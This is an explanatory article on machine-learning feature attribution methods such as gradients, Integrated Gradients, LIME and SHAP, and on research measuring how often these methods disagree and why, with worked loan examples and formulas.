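# Which feature attribution methods work: disagreement among methods and researchers, and tests against ground truth

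## What does a feature attribution method compute?

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of machine learning models. A model is a function, fitted to data, that takes a list of features as input and returns a prediction. The features of a loan application might be income, existing debt and the number of missed payments. The features of a photograph are its pixels, and those of a sentence are its words. An attribution method takes a model and one input and returns a score for how much each feature contributed to that prediction. The score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. In symbols, the model is $f$, the input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and the scores are $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$. If the model sorts inputs into several classes, $f$ is its output for the class being explained.

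People who have to act on a prediction can use the scores to examine the basis for it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare this list with what she knows about the disease. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) names judges and loan officers as people in the same position. An applicant whom a bank has turned down may also want the scores, since they might show which entries on the form counted against her.

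Developers use attributions to find faults in models. Ribeiro and his co-authors examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. They found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the available data but would fail elsewhere, is called a spurious cue. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes how attributions revealed a flaw in the architecture of a chemistry network. Several atoms in one molecule had received identical scores although they had different neighbours.

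In a third case, Ribeiro and his co-authors built the fault themselves. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, 12 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using. After seeing them, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

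If the scores are wrong, the developer repairs something that was not broken, and the loan applicant contests the wrong entry.

### Scores from derivatives

Gradient-based methods compute scores from the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. The plainest of them, the gradient method, uses the derivative itself:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The score is large if a tiny change in feature $i$ would change the output a lot. For images, researchers draw the scores as a heat map, often called a saliency map, and often drop the signs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggests that dropping the signs can help because the same kind of object can produce either sign. For example, the derivatives are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background.

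A derivative measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Take a linear model, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$. The gradient for income is the weight $w_i$ for every applicant, rich or poor. Gradient times input multiplies by the feature's value,

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

and so returns $w_i x_i$, the amount that income adds to this applicant's score. The multiplication has a side effect that Smilkov and colleagues point out. If black pixels have the value 0, they always score 0, so the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

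Both methods go wrong where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable case: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only input there is and moving it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects derivatives along the whole straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

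$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable case, with $x' = 0$, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the line. The inventors found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the exact value.

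SmoothGrad deals with another defect. Gradient maps of images look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the derivatives fluctuate meaninglessly over tiny distances. Their method adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting gradients:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

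They got the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They also conceded that the speckles may be accurate because the network really does rely on scattered pixels, in which case the smoother map looks better but is less accurate.

### Scores from hidden features

Perturbation-based methods change or hide parts of the input and watch the output. They need no derivatives, so they work on any model that someone can run. Occlusion hides one feature at a time and records the drop:

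$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with feature $i$ replaced by some neutral value, for instance a grey patch over part of a photograph.

LIME (the name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") hides many features at once. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise: words in a text, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. It then generates thousands of variants in which a random selection of the parts is missing, runs the model on each, and gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Finally it fits a simple model $g$ to the results, and the coefficients of $g$ are the scores:

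$$\arg\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

In this formula, $z$ is a variant, $z'$ is the list of zeros and ones that records which parts it still contains, $D$ is a measure of distance, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ short, say to ten words. Ribeiro and colleagues name two weaknesses. First, a model that is strongly non-linear even close to the input has no faithful linear summary. Second, some behaviour can't be described by which parts are present. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and absent patches can't explain the label.

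SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its rule from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the joint earnings of a group among its members. Each member receives the average of what he adds on joining, taken over all the orders in which the members could arrive. SHAP treats the features as members and the prediction as the earnings. With $N$ for the set of all features,

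$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.8, and only two features matter, missed payments and debt. The model's expected output is 0.1 with both features hidden, 0.3 with only missed payments visible, and 0.2 with only debt visible. Missed payments add 0.2 if they are revealed first and 0.6 if they are revealed second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Debt adds 0.1 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.3.

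With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, puts the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features, so programs approximate. Kernel SHAP, the version for arbitrary models, runs the same kind of weighted regression as LIME but with different weights, which Lundberg and Lee chose so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. The expectation in $v(S)$ is also hard to compute, and a common shortcut treats the features as independent. For a linear model, the shortcut gives feature $i$ an attribution of $w_i (x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, so the attribution to income is proportional to its difference from the average income.

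### Scores from inside the network

Some methods work only on neural networks, because they use quantities from the layers between input and output. DeepLIFT compares two runs of the network, one on the actual input and one on a reference input that the user picks. It passes the difference between the two outputs backwards, layer by layer, dividing it at each neuron among the neurons that feed it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, stress that DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass and still transmits a signal where the gradient is zero. An older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), redistributes the output itself backwards, keeping the total the same from one layer to the next. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that the basic form of LRP reduces to gradient times input in networks with piecewise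 linear activation functions.

Grad-CAM applies to image classifiers with convolutional layers. Each layer produces a stack of small maps that record where in the image the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, keeps the positive part and stretches the result to the size of the image. Users normally choose the last convolutional layer. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) gives the usual reason, that this layer offers the best compromise between recognising whole objects and locating them. The output is a blurry region, whereas other methods score individual pixels.

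Many language models compute attention weights, which set how much of each word's information goes into the next step. These weights can be used as attribution scores without extra computation. Sundararajan and colleagues objected early on that attention is only one of several routes by which a word can affect the output. In a recurrent network with attention, which processes a text word by word, a word also affects the output through the network's running memory, and the attention weights leave out that influence.

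### Baseline, completeness and linearity

A method hides a feature by replacing it with a value from a baseline, a reference input or set of inputs that represents the feature's absence. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-black picture for image networks and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text. They recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's output is close to zero, and they acknowledge that an image of pure noise would meet the first condition as well as a black one. Sarpong and Commey list other candidates, including the average of the data, random draws from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. The choice determines what the scores compare, so an applicant's income can count in her favour when the baseline is no income but against her when the baseline is the average applicant.

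Completeness is the property that the scores add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

SHAP uses the average output in place of $f(x')$. In the loan example, the Shapley values sum to 0.7, which is 0.8 minus 0.1. Occlusion gives the missed payments 0.6 and the debt 0.5, a total of 1.1, because it counts the joint effect of the two features twice. Other names for the property are local accuracy, efficiency and summation-to-delta. It matters most when people use the model's output as a quantity, as an insurer does with a premium. It constrains only the total, so a method that put the entire 0.7 on the debt would also satisfy it.

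| Method | What it uses | Reference point | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivatives at the input | None | No |
| Gradient times input | Derivatives at the input | Zero, implicitly | For linear models, not in general |
| SmoothGrad | Derivatives around the input | None | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives between baseline and input | Chosen baseline | Yes |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | Replacement value | Not in general |
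| LIME | Outputs only | Replacement value | Approximate at best |
| SHAP | Outputs only | Average over data | Yes |

If a bank builds a third model as a weighted sum of two others, $f = a f_1 + b f_2$, a method that satisfies linearity returns the same weighted sum of their explanations, $\phi(f) = a\,\phi(f_1) + b\,\phi(f_2)$. The models need not be linear. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all satisfy linearity if the baseline stays fixed, because each consists of derivatives, differences or averages. Dropping the signs of the scores breaks linearity, and so can LIME's step of keeping only a few words.

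### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer

The scores in an explanation can add up correctly and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language models whose terms are now common, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier authors had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For the husky classifier, a heat map that highlighted the animal would be plausible but false. A heat map of the snow is faithful, though most people would think the method had made a mistake.

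Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may be worse off than with no explanation. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't show whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the system than without it, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though none of the highlights reflect the model's reasoning.

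They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also expect that no method will be perfectly faithful, because explanations lose information by simplifying. They would prefer that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

Ideally, an attribution's accuracy would be measured against ground truth, the correct attribution, which experimenters know when they have built the data or the model to have it. Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary trained network. Its developer can read every weight and compute the output for any input, but the weights don't list how much each pixel contributed. Looking at the explanation doesn't help much either. If a bank's explanation gives the highest score to the applicant's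 postcode, the model may be relying on postcodes or the method may have erred, and the explanation would look the same in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of had this problem, so they used mathematical proof to determine which methods satisfy properties that any acceptable method should have. In the same year, Smilkov and colleagues tested the plausibility of their maps by checking by eye whether the highlights fell on the object.

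Very simple models are an exception. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input, so they could read off which features mattered. They called these the "gold" features. The usual term, gold standard, is broader than ground truth. It covers any reference that people accept as correct for scoring, including words that human annotators have marked as relevant. Those marks describe the task and may have nothing to do with the model. Even for a simple model, the gold features show only which features it used, not how much each one contributed. For the linear model above, $w_i$, $w_i x_i$ and $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$ could each be defended as the contribution of feature $i$.

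For larger networks, where methods often conflict, researchers have looked for other ways to test them. The easiest is to compare a new method with an established one and count it as good if it ranks the features similarly. In tests with randomised models, experimenters scramble the network's learned weights and check whether the explanation changes, as it should if it depends on them. In removal tests, they delete the features with the highest scores and measure how much the output changes. Other experimenters construct data or models in which they know beforehand which features matter. Some ask people to mark the words or image regions they consider relevant, and compare the scores with the marks.

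## How often do the methods disagree?

If a bank runs both LIME and SHAP on one loan application, the two methods may give their highest scores to different entries. Krishna, Han and colleagues named this the disagreement problem and measured how common it is in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024). They interviewed data scientists, ran an experiment on six attribution methods, and conducted a second study of how people choose between conflicting explanations.

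### What data scientists count as a disagreement

Two methods almost never give exactly the same scores, so a measure of disagreement has to specify which differences matter. Krishna and colleagues asked people who use the methods at work which differences matter to them. They interviewed 25 data scientists from three American technology and finance companies for half an hour each. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the resulting explanations disagree.

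The 25 participants described four kinds of disagreement between explanations. They typically read only an explanation's top five to ten features. Twenty-one called these features the most critical information they relied on, and considered two explanations with different top features to disagree. Nineteen checked whether the signs differed. One of them had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Eighteen compared the order of the top features, and 16 compared the order of particular features, such as whether salary ranked above credit score. Hardly anyone cared about the sizes of the scores. Twenty-four thought these couldn't be compared between methods, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides up the prediction.

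The researchers recruited through the companies' mailing lists on explainable machine learning and accepted only people who already used attribution methods. Such people are probably more likely than other data scientists to run several methods and notice when they conflict. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, 21 out of 25 would be consistent with a true share of about 65% to 94%. And we can't tell from interviews what share of predictions the methods conflict on, because by "often" a person may mean one prediction in three or one in fifty.

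### Six measures and one example

To find that share, Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision as follows, with features ranked by the absolute value of their scores.

| Feature | Score in A | Rank in A | Score in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 | 1 | +0.4 | 2 |
| Debt | −0.3 | 2 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Age | +0.2 | 3 | +0.1 | 4 |
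| Area | +0.1 | 4 | −0.2 | 3 |

Four of the measures consider only the top $k$ features of each explanation. Feature agreement is the fraction that the two top lists share:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Here $T_k(A)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked features in A. With $k = 3$, the top features are income, debt and age in A, and debt, income and area in B. They share income and debt, so feature agreement is 2/3. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations. Both explanations give income a positive sign and debt a negative one, so sign agreement is also 2/3. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both. Income and debt have swapped places, so rank agreement is 0. Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same position, so it is also 0.

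The remaining two measures compare the order of all the features, or of any set that the user cares about. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ features without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. Every feature in the example moves by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of pairs that both explanations put in the same order. There are six pairs. The explanations reverse income and debt, and they reverse age and area, which leaves 4/6.

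So the same two explanations agree fairly well or not at all, depending on the measure. Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any other measure is below 0.75. By this rule, the two explanations conflict on five of the six measures.

Rank agreement is so low because it counts a shared feature only if both explanations give it the same rank. In an appendix, the researchers try a less strict version that gives each shared feature a score of $1 - |d_i|/k$, where $d_i$ is the difference between its two ranks and $k$ is the number of top features compared. Income and debt then score 2/3 each, and the total divided by three is 0.44 instead of 0. The treatment of signs matters even more. If the features were sorted from most positive to most negative, both explanations would give the order income, age, area, debt, and the rank correlation would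 be 1.

### Results for tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, which makes 15 pairs: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For methods that depend on sampling, they either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work had recommended. Sampling noise therefore explains little of the disagreement.

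They used two tabular datasets. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the dataset named after it describes 4,937 defendants by seven features, including age, race and number of earlier crimes. The models predicted whether the tool rated a defendant as low or high risk. The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. The researchers trained four models on each dataset: a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers, a random forest and a set of gradient-boosted trees. The last two have no usable derivatives, so only LIME and Kernel SHAP could explain them.

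For the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. On those defendants, features near the top of one method's ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other's. These are the worst cases among the 1,198 defendants in the test set, and the paper doesn't report how many had a negative correlation. On average, the methods agreed most when measured by feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement.

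The averages need a comparison with chance. The researchers set $k$ to 5 on COMPAS, which has seven features, so any two top-five sets share at least three. Feature agreement therefore can't drop below 0.6. Two random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement, just under the threshold for a non-trivial disagreement, but only 0.14 on rank agreement. So a feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance here, and combined with a rank agreement of 0.3, it wouldn't show that the methods mostly agree about which features matter and differ about their order.

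The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations regardless of the model, the measure or the value of $k$, and so did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs, such as the gradient and Integrated Gradients, disagreed more. An average over all 15 pairs of methods would therefore depend heavily on which methods the researchers had included.

Krishna and colleagues also found that the methods disagreed at least as much on the neural networks as on the logistic regressions. They suggest that a complicated model is harder to summarise, so methods are more likely to get it wrong in different ways. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS. They thought this might be because German Credit has 20 features, which can be ordered in many more ways than the seven in COMPAS. A further test on datasets with up to 128 features gave this explanation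 little support, since overall disagreement didn't change drastically. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP had much lower correlations with the other methods on the largest dataset.

The methods disagreed more on text. The model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that sorted sentences from news articles into four topics. The researchers explained 7,600 of its predictions and set $k$ to 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so fewer than about one in ten of the top words had the same position in both lists. Random orderings of a sentence that long would score around 0.02, so the methods did only slightly better than chance. Feature agreement reached 0.61 for the gradient and gradient times input, against 0.25 for random orderings. The gradient-based methods correlated better with one another than with the perturbation-based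 ones. LIME's average rank correlation with all other methods was 0.27, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.11.

The highest and lowest agreement figures both came from the images. The researchers explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for 1,449 photographs. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole segments of each photograph, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Even their signed rank agreement, the strictest measure, was 0.82. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so the two orderings were unrelated.

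Krishna and colleagues infer that the disagreement may depend on how finely the features divide the image. This is plausible because a method can rank thousands of pixels wrongly and still rank the right object first. But the experiment never compares the same two methods at both levels of detail, so it can't separate the effect of the features from that of the methods. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed on COMPAS, which had only seven features.

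The paper describes disagreement as moderate to high across all three kinds of data, though slightly lower on variants of its measures, such as the softer rank agreement.

### What changes with the number of words

The value of $k$ can matter as much as the choice of measure. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, studied its effect on DistilBERT, a small language model they trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The features were tokens (words or pieces of words). The sentence pairs had 21 tokens on average but ranged from 5 to 113. If $k$ were 11 for every pair, the top list would contain every token of the shortest pair but only about a tenth of the tokens in the longest. Agreement rises automatically as $k$ approaches the length of the text.

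They compared LIME, a version of SHAP called Partition SHAP, and two gradient-based methods, each with and without multiplication by the input. Their measure, agreement@k, takes every token that at least one method has in its top $k$ and averages the share of methods that include it. For two methods that have $m$ of their top $k$ tokens in common, this works out as

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{k}{2k - m}$$

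The result is 1 if the lists contain the same tokens and 0.5 if they have none in common. The loan example would score 0.75 on this measure and 0.67 on feature agreement, so figures from the two studies can't be compared directly.

LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, especially when $k$ was small. Every pair that included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input was in the group with the lowest agreement. In Krishna and colleagues' news experiment, by contrast, the gradient-based methods agreed most with one another. The two studies differ in model, task, measure and version of SHAP, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results. Kamp and colleagues tested only one model and warn against generalising from it.

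They also compared the methods' results with human annotations. For each pair of sentences, at least three annotators had marked the words they thought explained the correct answer, about four on average. With a fixed $k$, the plain gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP matched these marks best. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether gradient-based or perturbation-based methods match human marks better. A good match is evidence that an explanation seems plausible to people, but not that it is faithful to the model.

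Kamp and colleagues chose $k$ separately for each explanation instead of fixing it. They counted a token as important if its score was higher than those of both its neighbours and above the average for the text. This rule selected 4.5 tokens on average for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input then agreed better with the other methods, and the advantage of the others disappeared. The size of the gains depended on which fixed $k$ the rule was compared with. For gradient times input, the improvement was 0.10 over a fixed $k$ of 1, but 0.02 over a fixed $k$ of 4, the number of words that people marked on average. There was no improvement over a fixed $k$ above 5.

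The rule also skips a high-scoring word next to a higher-scoring one, because both may belong to the same phrase. A follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), found that different methods systematically pick different classes of words, and that the differences shrink when phrases are compared instead. For example, if one method highlights "man" and another highlights "suit" in "a man in a suit", they pick different words from the same phrase. Using coarser features, such as segments of a photograph, can therefore remove some disagreements without changing the methods.

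### Measurements in other fields

*Why Don't XAI Techniques Agree?* (Roy, Laberge and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME and SHAP on models that predict which parts of a program contain defects. *XMENTOR* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) continued this work on data from Java projects and added a third method, BreakDown, whose scores add up to the prediction as SHAP's do. SHAP and BreakDown agreed most, and LIME and BreakDown least. For one file, LIME and SHAP both gave the highest score to the number of lines, but SHAP ranked the number of deleted lines second and LIME ranked it fifth.

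Methods disagreed about the order of features far more often than about their signs. Roy and colleagues took the features that both explanations had in their top $k$, then counted how many had different ranks and how many had different signs. In the loan example, two features would have different ranks and none would have different signs. Some of this gap arises because a sign has only two possible values. Two methods that assigned signs at random would still match half the time, whereas random ranks would rarely match.

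Since 2025, several applied studies, most of them medical, have reported how well SHAP and LIME agree on their own data. The results range from close agreement to almost none. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, the two methods had the same top three features: a measure of how well the heart pumps, diabetes and age. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, they shared between one and four of the top five, depending on the model and disease stage. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* reports correlations from 0.24 to 0.83 for models that infer gaze direction from electrical signals around the eyes. The lowest correlations come from *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, where no two of SHAP, LIME and permutation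 importance correlated above 0.11.

Some of these comparisons set explanations of single predictions against measures of the model's overall behavior. Permutation importance shuffles one feature across the test set and records the loss of accuracy, so it describes the model in general rather than a single prediction. The gaze study also compares LIME's explanations of selected predictions with SHAP's overall ranking of the features. A feature can be unimportant on average but decisive for one patient, in which case the two rankings should differ.

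Even so, the medical and gaze results cast doubt on the suggestion that disagreement grows with model complexity. In the hepatitis study, logistic regression had the lowest average overlap between SHAP and LIME, 2.5 features out of five, and the random forest had the highest, 4 out of five. In the gaze study, the 0.24 came from a single decision tree and the 0.83 from a random forest, which combines many trees. Both studies used few explanations per model, so they don't establish the opposite trend either.

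*CID* (2025), which proposes a method based on counterfactual examples, also reports close agreement among three existing methods, using feature agreement with $k = 4$. SHAP, LIME and DiCE, an older counterfactual method, mostly selected the same features, while the new method selected others.

A recent measurement on language models resembles the news experiment more than the DistilBERT one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies attribution to patterns of activity that an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracted from inside a language model. Two gradient-based methods correlated strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP. None of the three correlated much with the weights of a simple classifier trained on the same patterns, although one might have expected those weights to show which patterns mattered.

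The same method can also give different results when it is run again. Kernel SHAP estimates its scores from a random sample of background data, which can change between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares repeated runs on the same predictions. The share of comparisons that exceeded the threshold for disagreement rounded to zero when measured by the distance between the lists of scores, but was between 10% and 65% on a dataset of borrowers when measured by the overlap of the top three features, because small changes in the scores were enough to alter the ranking. For one type of neural network, the leading feature came first in only 70% of runs on that dataset when the background sample was random, compared with 96% to 97% on two other datasets.

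So before attributing a conflict to a difference between two methods, a researcher needs to know how much each method's results vary between runs. Sarpong and Commey similarly distinguish instability within one method from disagreement between methods. Integrated Gradients is unstable if it ranks features in a new order with the same baseline and number of samples, but a conflict between the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP is unsurprising because they compute different quantities.

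### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In their second study, Krishna and colleagues showed each of 25 people five pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions of the COMPAS neural network. Thirteen participants were from universities and 12 from companies, and 12 of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. In 68% of the responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked pairs with high disagreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is, but it does show that their measures roughly match what people perceive as a conflict.

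Participants who saw any disagreement then had to say which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases, they answered that it depends. Otherwise, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the two methods, but gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. Participants from companies chose SHAP more often than those from universities (80% versus 60%).

Participants gave three main kinds of reasons for their choices. In 33% of cases they considered one method better in principle, because of its theory or because its paper was more recent. In 32% they picked the explanation that matched their intuition. In 23% they said that LIME and SHAP were the methods to use for tabular data. A method's publication date and reputation don't show whether its scores are right for a particular prediction. Relying on intuition does involve looking at the particular explanation, but it favors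 explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are correct. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. Someone who expected earlier crimes to matter most could reject the same explanation as implausible, even if the model did rely on race.

A few participants said they would combine the two explanations. Roy and colleagues built a tool that does this for programmers by keeping the features to which most of the methods give the same rank and sign. Of the 42 practitioners they surveyed, 85% considered conflicts about rank the most troublesome kind, and nearly 90% preferred the merged explanation to the separate ones. The survey had first explained how merging addresses the disagreement, which may have encouraged that preference. The preference shows that people find one list easier to use than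 three, but a merged list could still be wrong about the model.

Krishna and colleagues also asked what people do at work. Nineteen of the 25 had used explanation methods and answered the question, and 14 of these had met disagreements. Seven of the 14 followed rules of their own, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Another five (36%) had no clear way of deciding, and several hoped that researchers would provide one. The paper's introduction and conclusion combine these two groups into a single figure of 86%, or 12 people. The other two said they would measure how faithful each explanation was to the model.

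## Why do they disagree about the same prediction?

Two methods can give different scores for one prediction without either having made a mistake, because they compute different quantities. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant up to one point for time in her current job, all of it earned in the first year, and half a point for each guarantor:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

An applicant with three years in her job and one guarantor, $x = (3, 1)$, gets 1.5 points.

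| Method | Baseline | Years in job | Guarantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | (0, 0) and (4, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The function is flat at three years, so the gradient for years in the job is 0. On the line from (0, 0), the derivative is 1 for the first third and 0 afterwards, so Integrated Gradients gives $3 \times \frac{1}{3} = 1$. The line from (2, 0) stays in the flat part, so the score is 0. SHAP compares her with two people, one with no time in a job and one with four years. She has one point more than the first and the same as the second, so the average difference is 0.5.

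The top feature is the guarantor in the first calculation, the job in the second, the guarantor in the third, and neither in the fourth, and all four calculations are right. If the applicant wants to know what would raise her score now, the gradient shows that another year in the job would add nothing. If she wants to know why the bank accepted her and refused her unemployed brother, who has no guarantor, she needs the comparison with (0, 0), in which the job counts most.

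Sarpong and Commey take this view furthest. They trace each method's results to choices about what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare the input with, which path to follow between them, which perturbations to try, and which quantity to pass back through the network. They think that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. But a method can also be wrong, and an example with a known formula shows only that these choices can cause disagreement, not how much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured comes from them.

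### How much the baseline explains

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that baselines cause most of the disagreement. They sort the methods for neural networks into four groups. Prediction-sensitive methods, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, measure how fast the output changes with the input. Fixed-reference methods, such as gradient times input and LRP, estimate contributions relative to a baseline built into the formula, usually zero. Reference-based methods, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, let the user choose the baseline. Shapley-based methods average over many baselines from the data. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's scores this way, and expected gradients averages those of Integrated Gradients.

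To compare the groups, they generated data from a formula they knew:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ follow normal distributions with averages of 0 and 2, $X_3$ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, $X_4$ is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They trained a network on 2,000 cases and explained its predictions for 1,000 others. The gradient was close to 1 for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ in every case. Gradient times input gave $X_2$ an average score of about 2, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave similar scores. When they used each feature's average as the baseline instead, the scores for $X_2$ centred on 0. The Shapley-based scores centred on 0 for every feature.

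For an input with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, the contributions are 1 and 2 when measured from zero, so $X_2$ ranks first. But $X_2$ looks irrelevant when they are measured from the averages, because its contribution drops to 0 while that of $X_1$ stays at 1.

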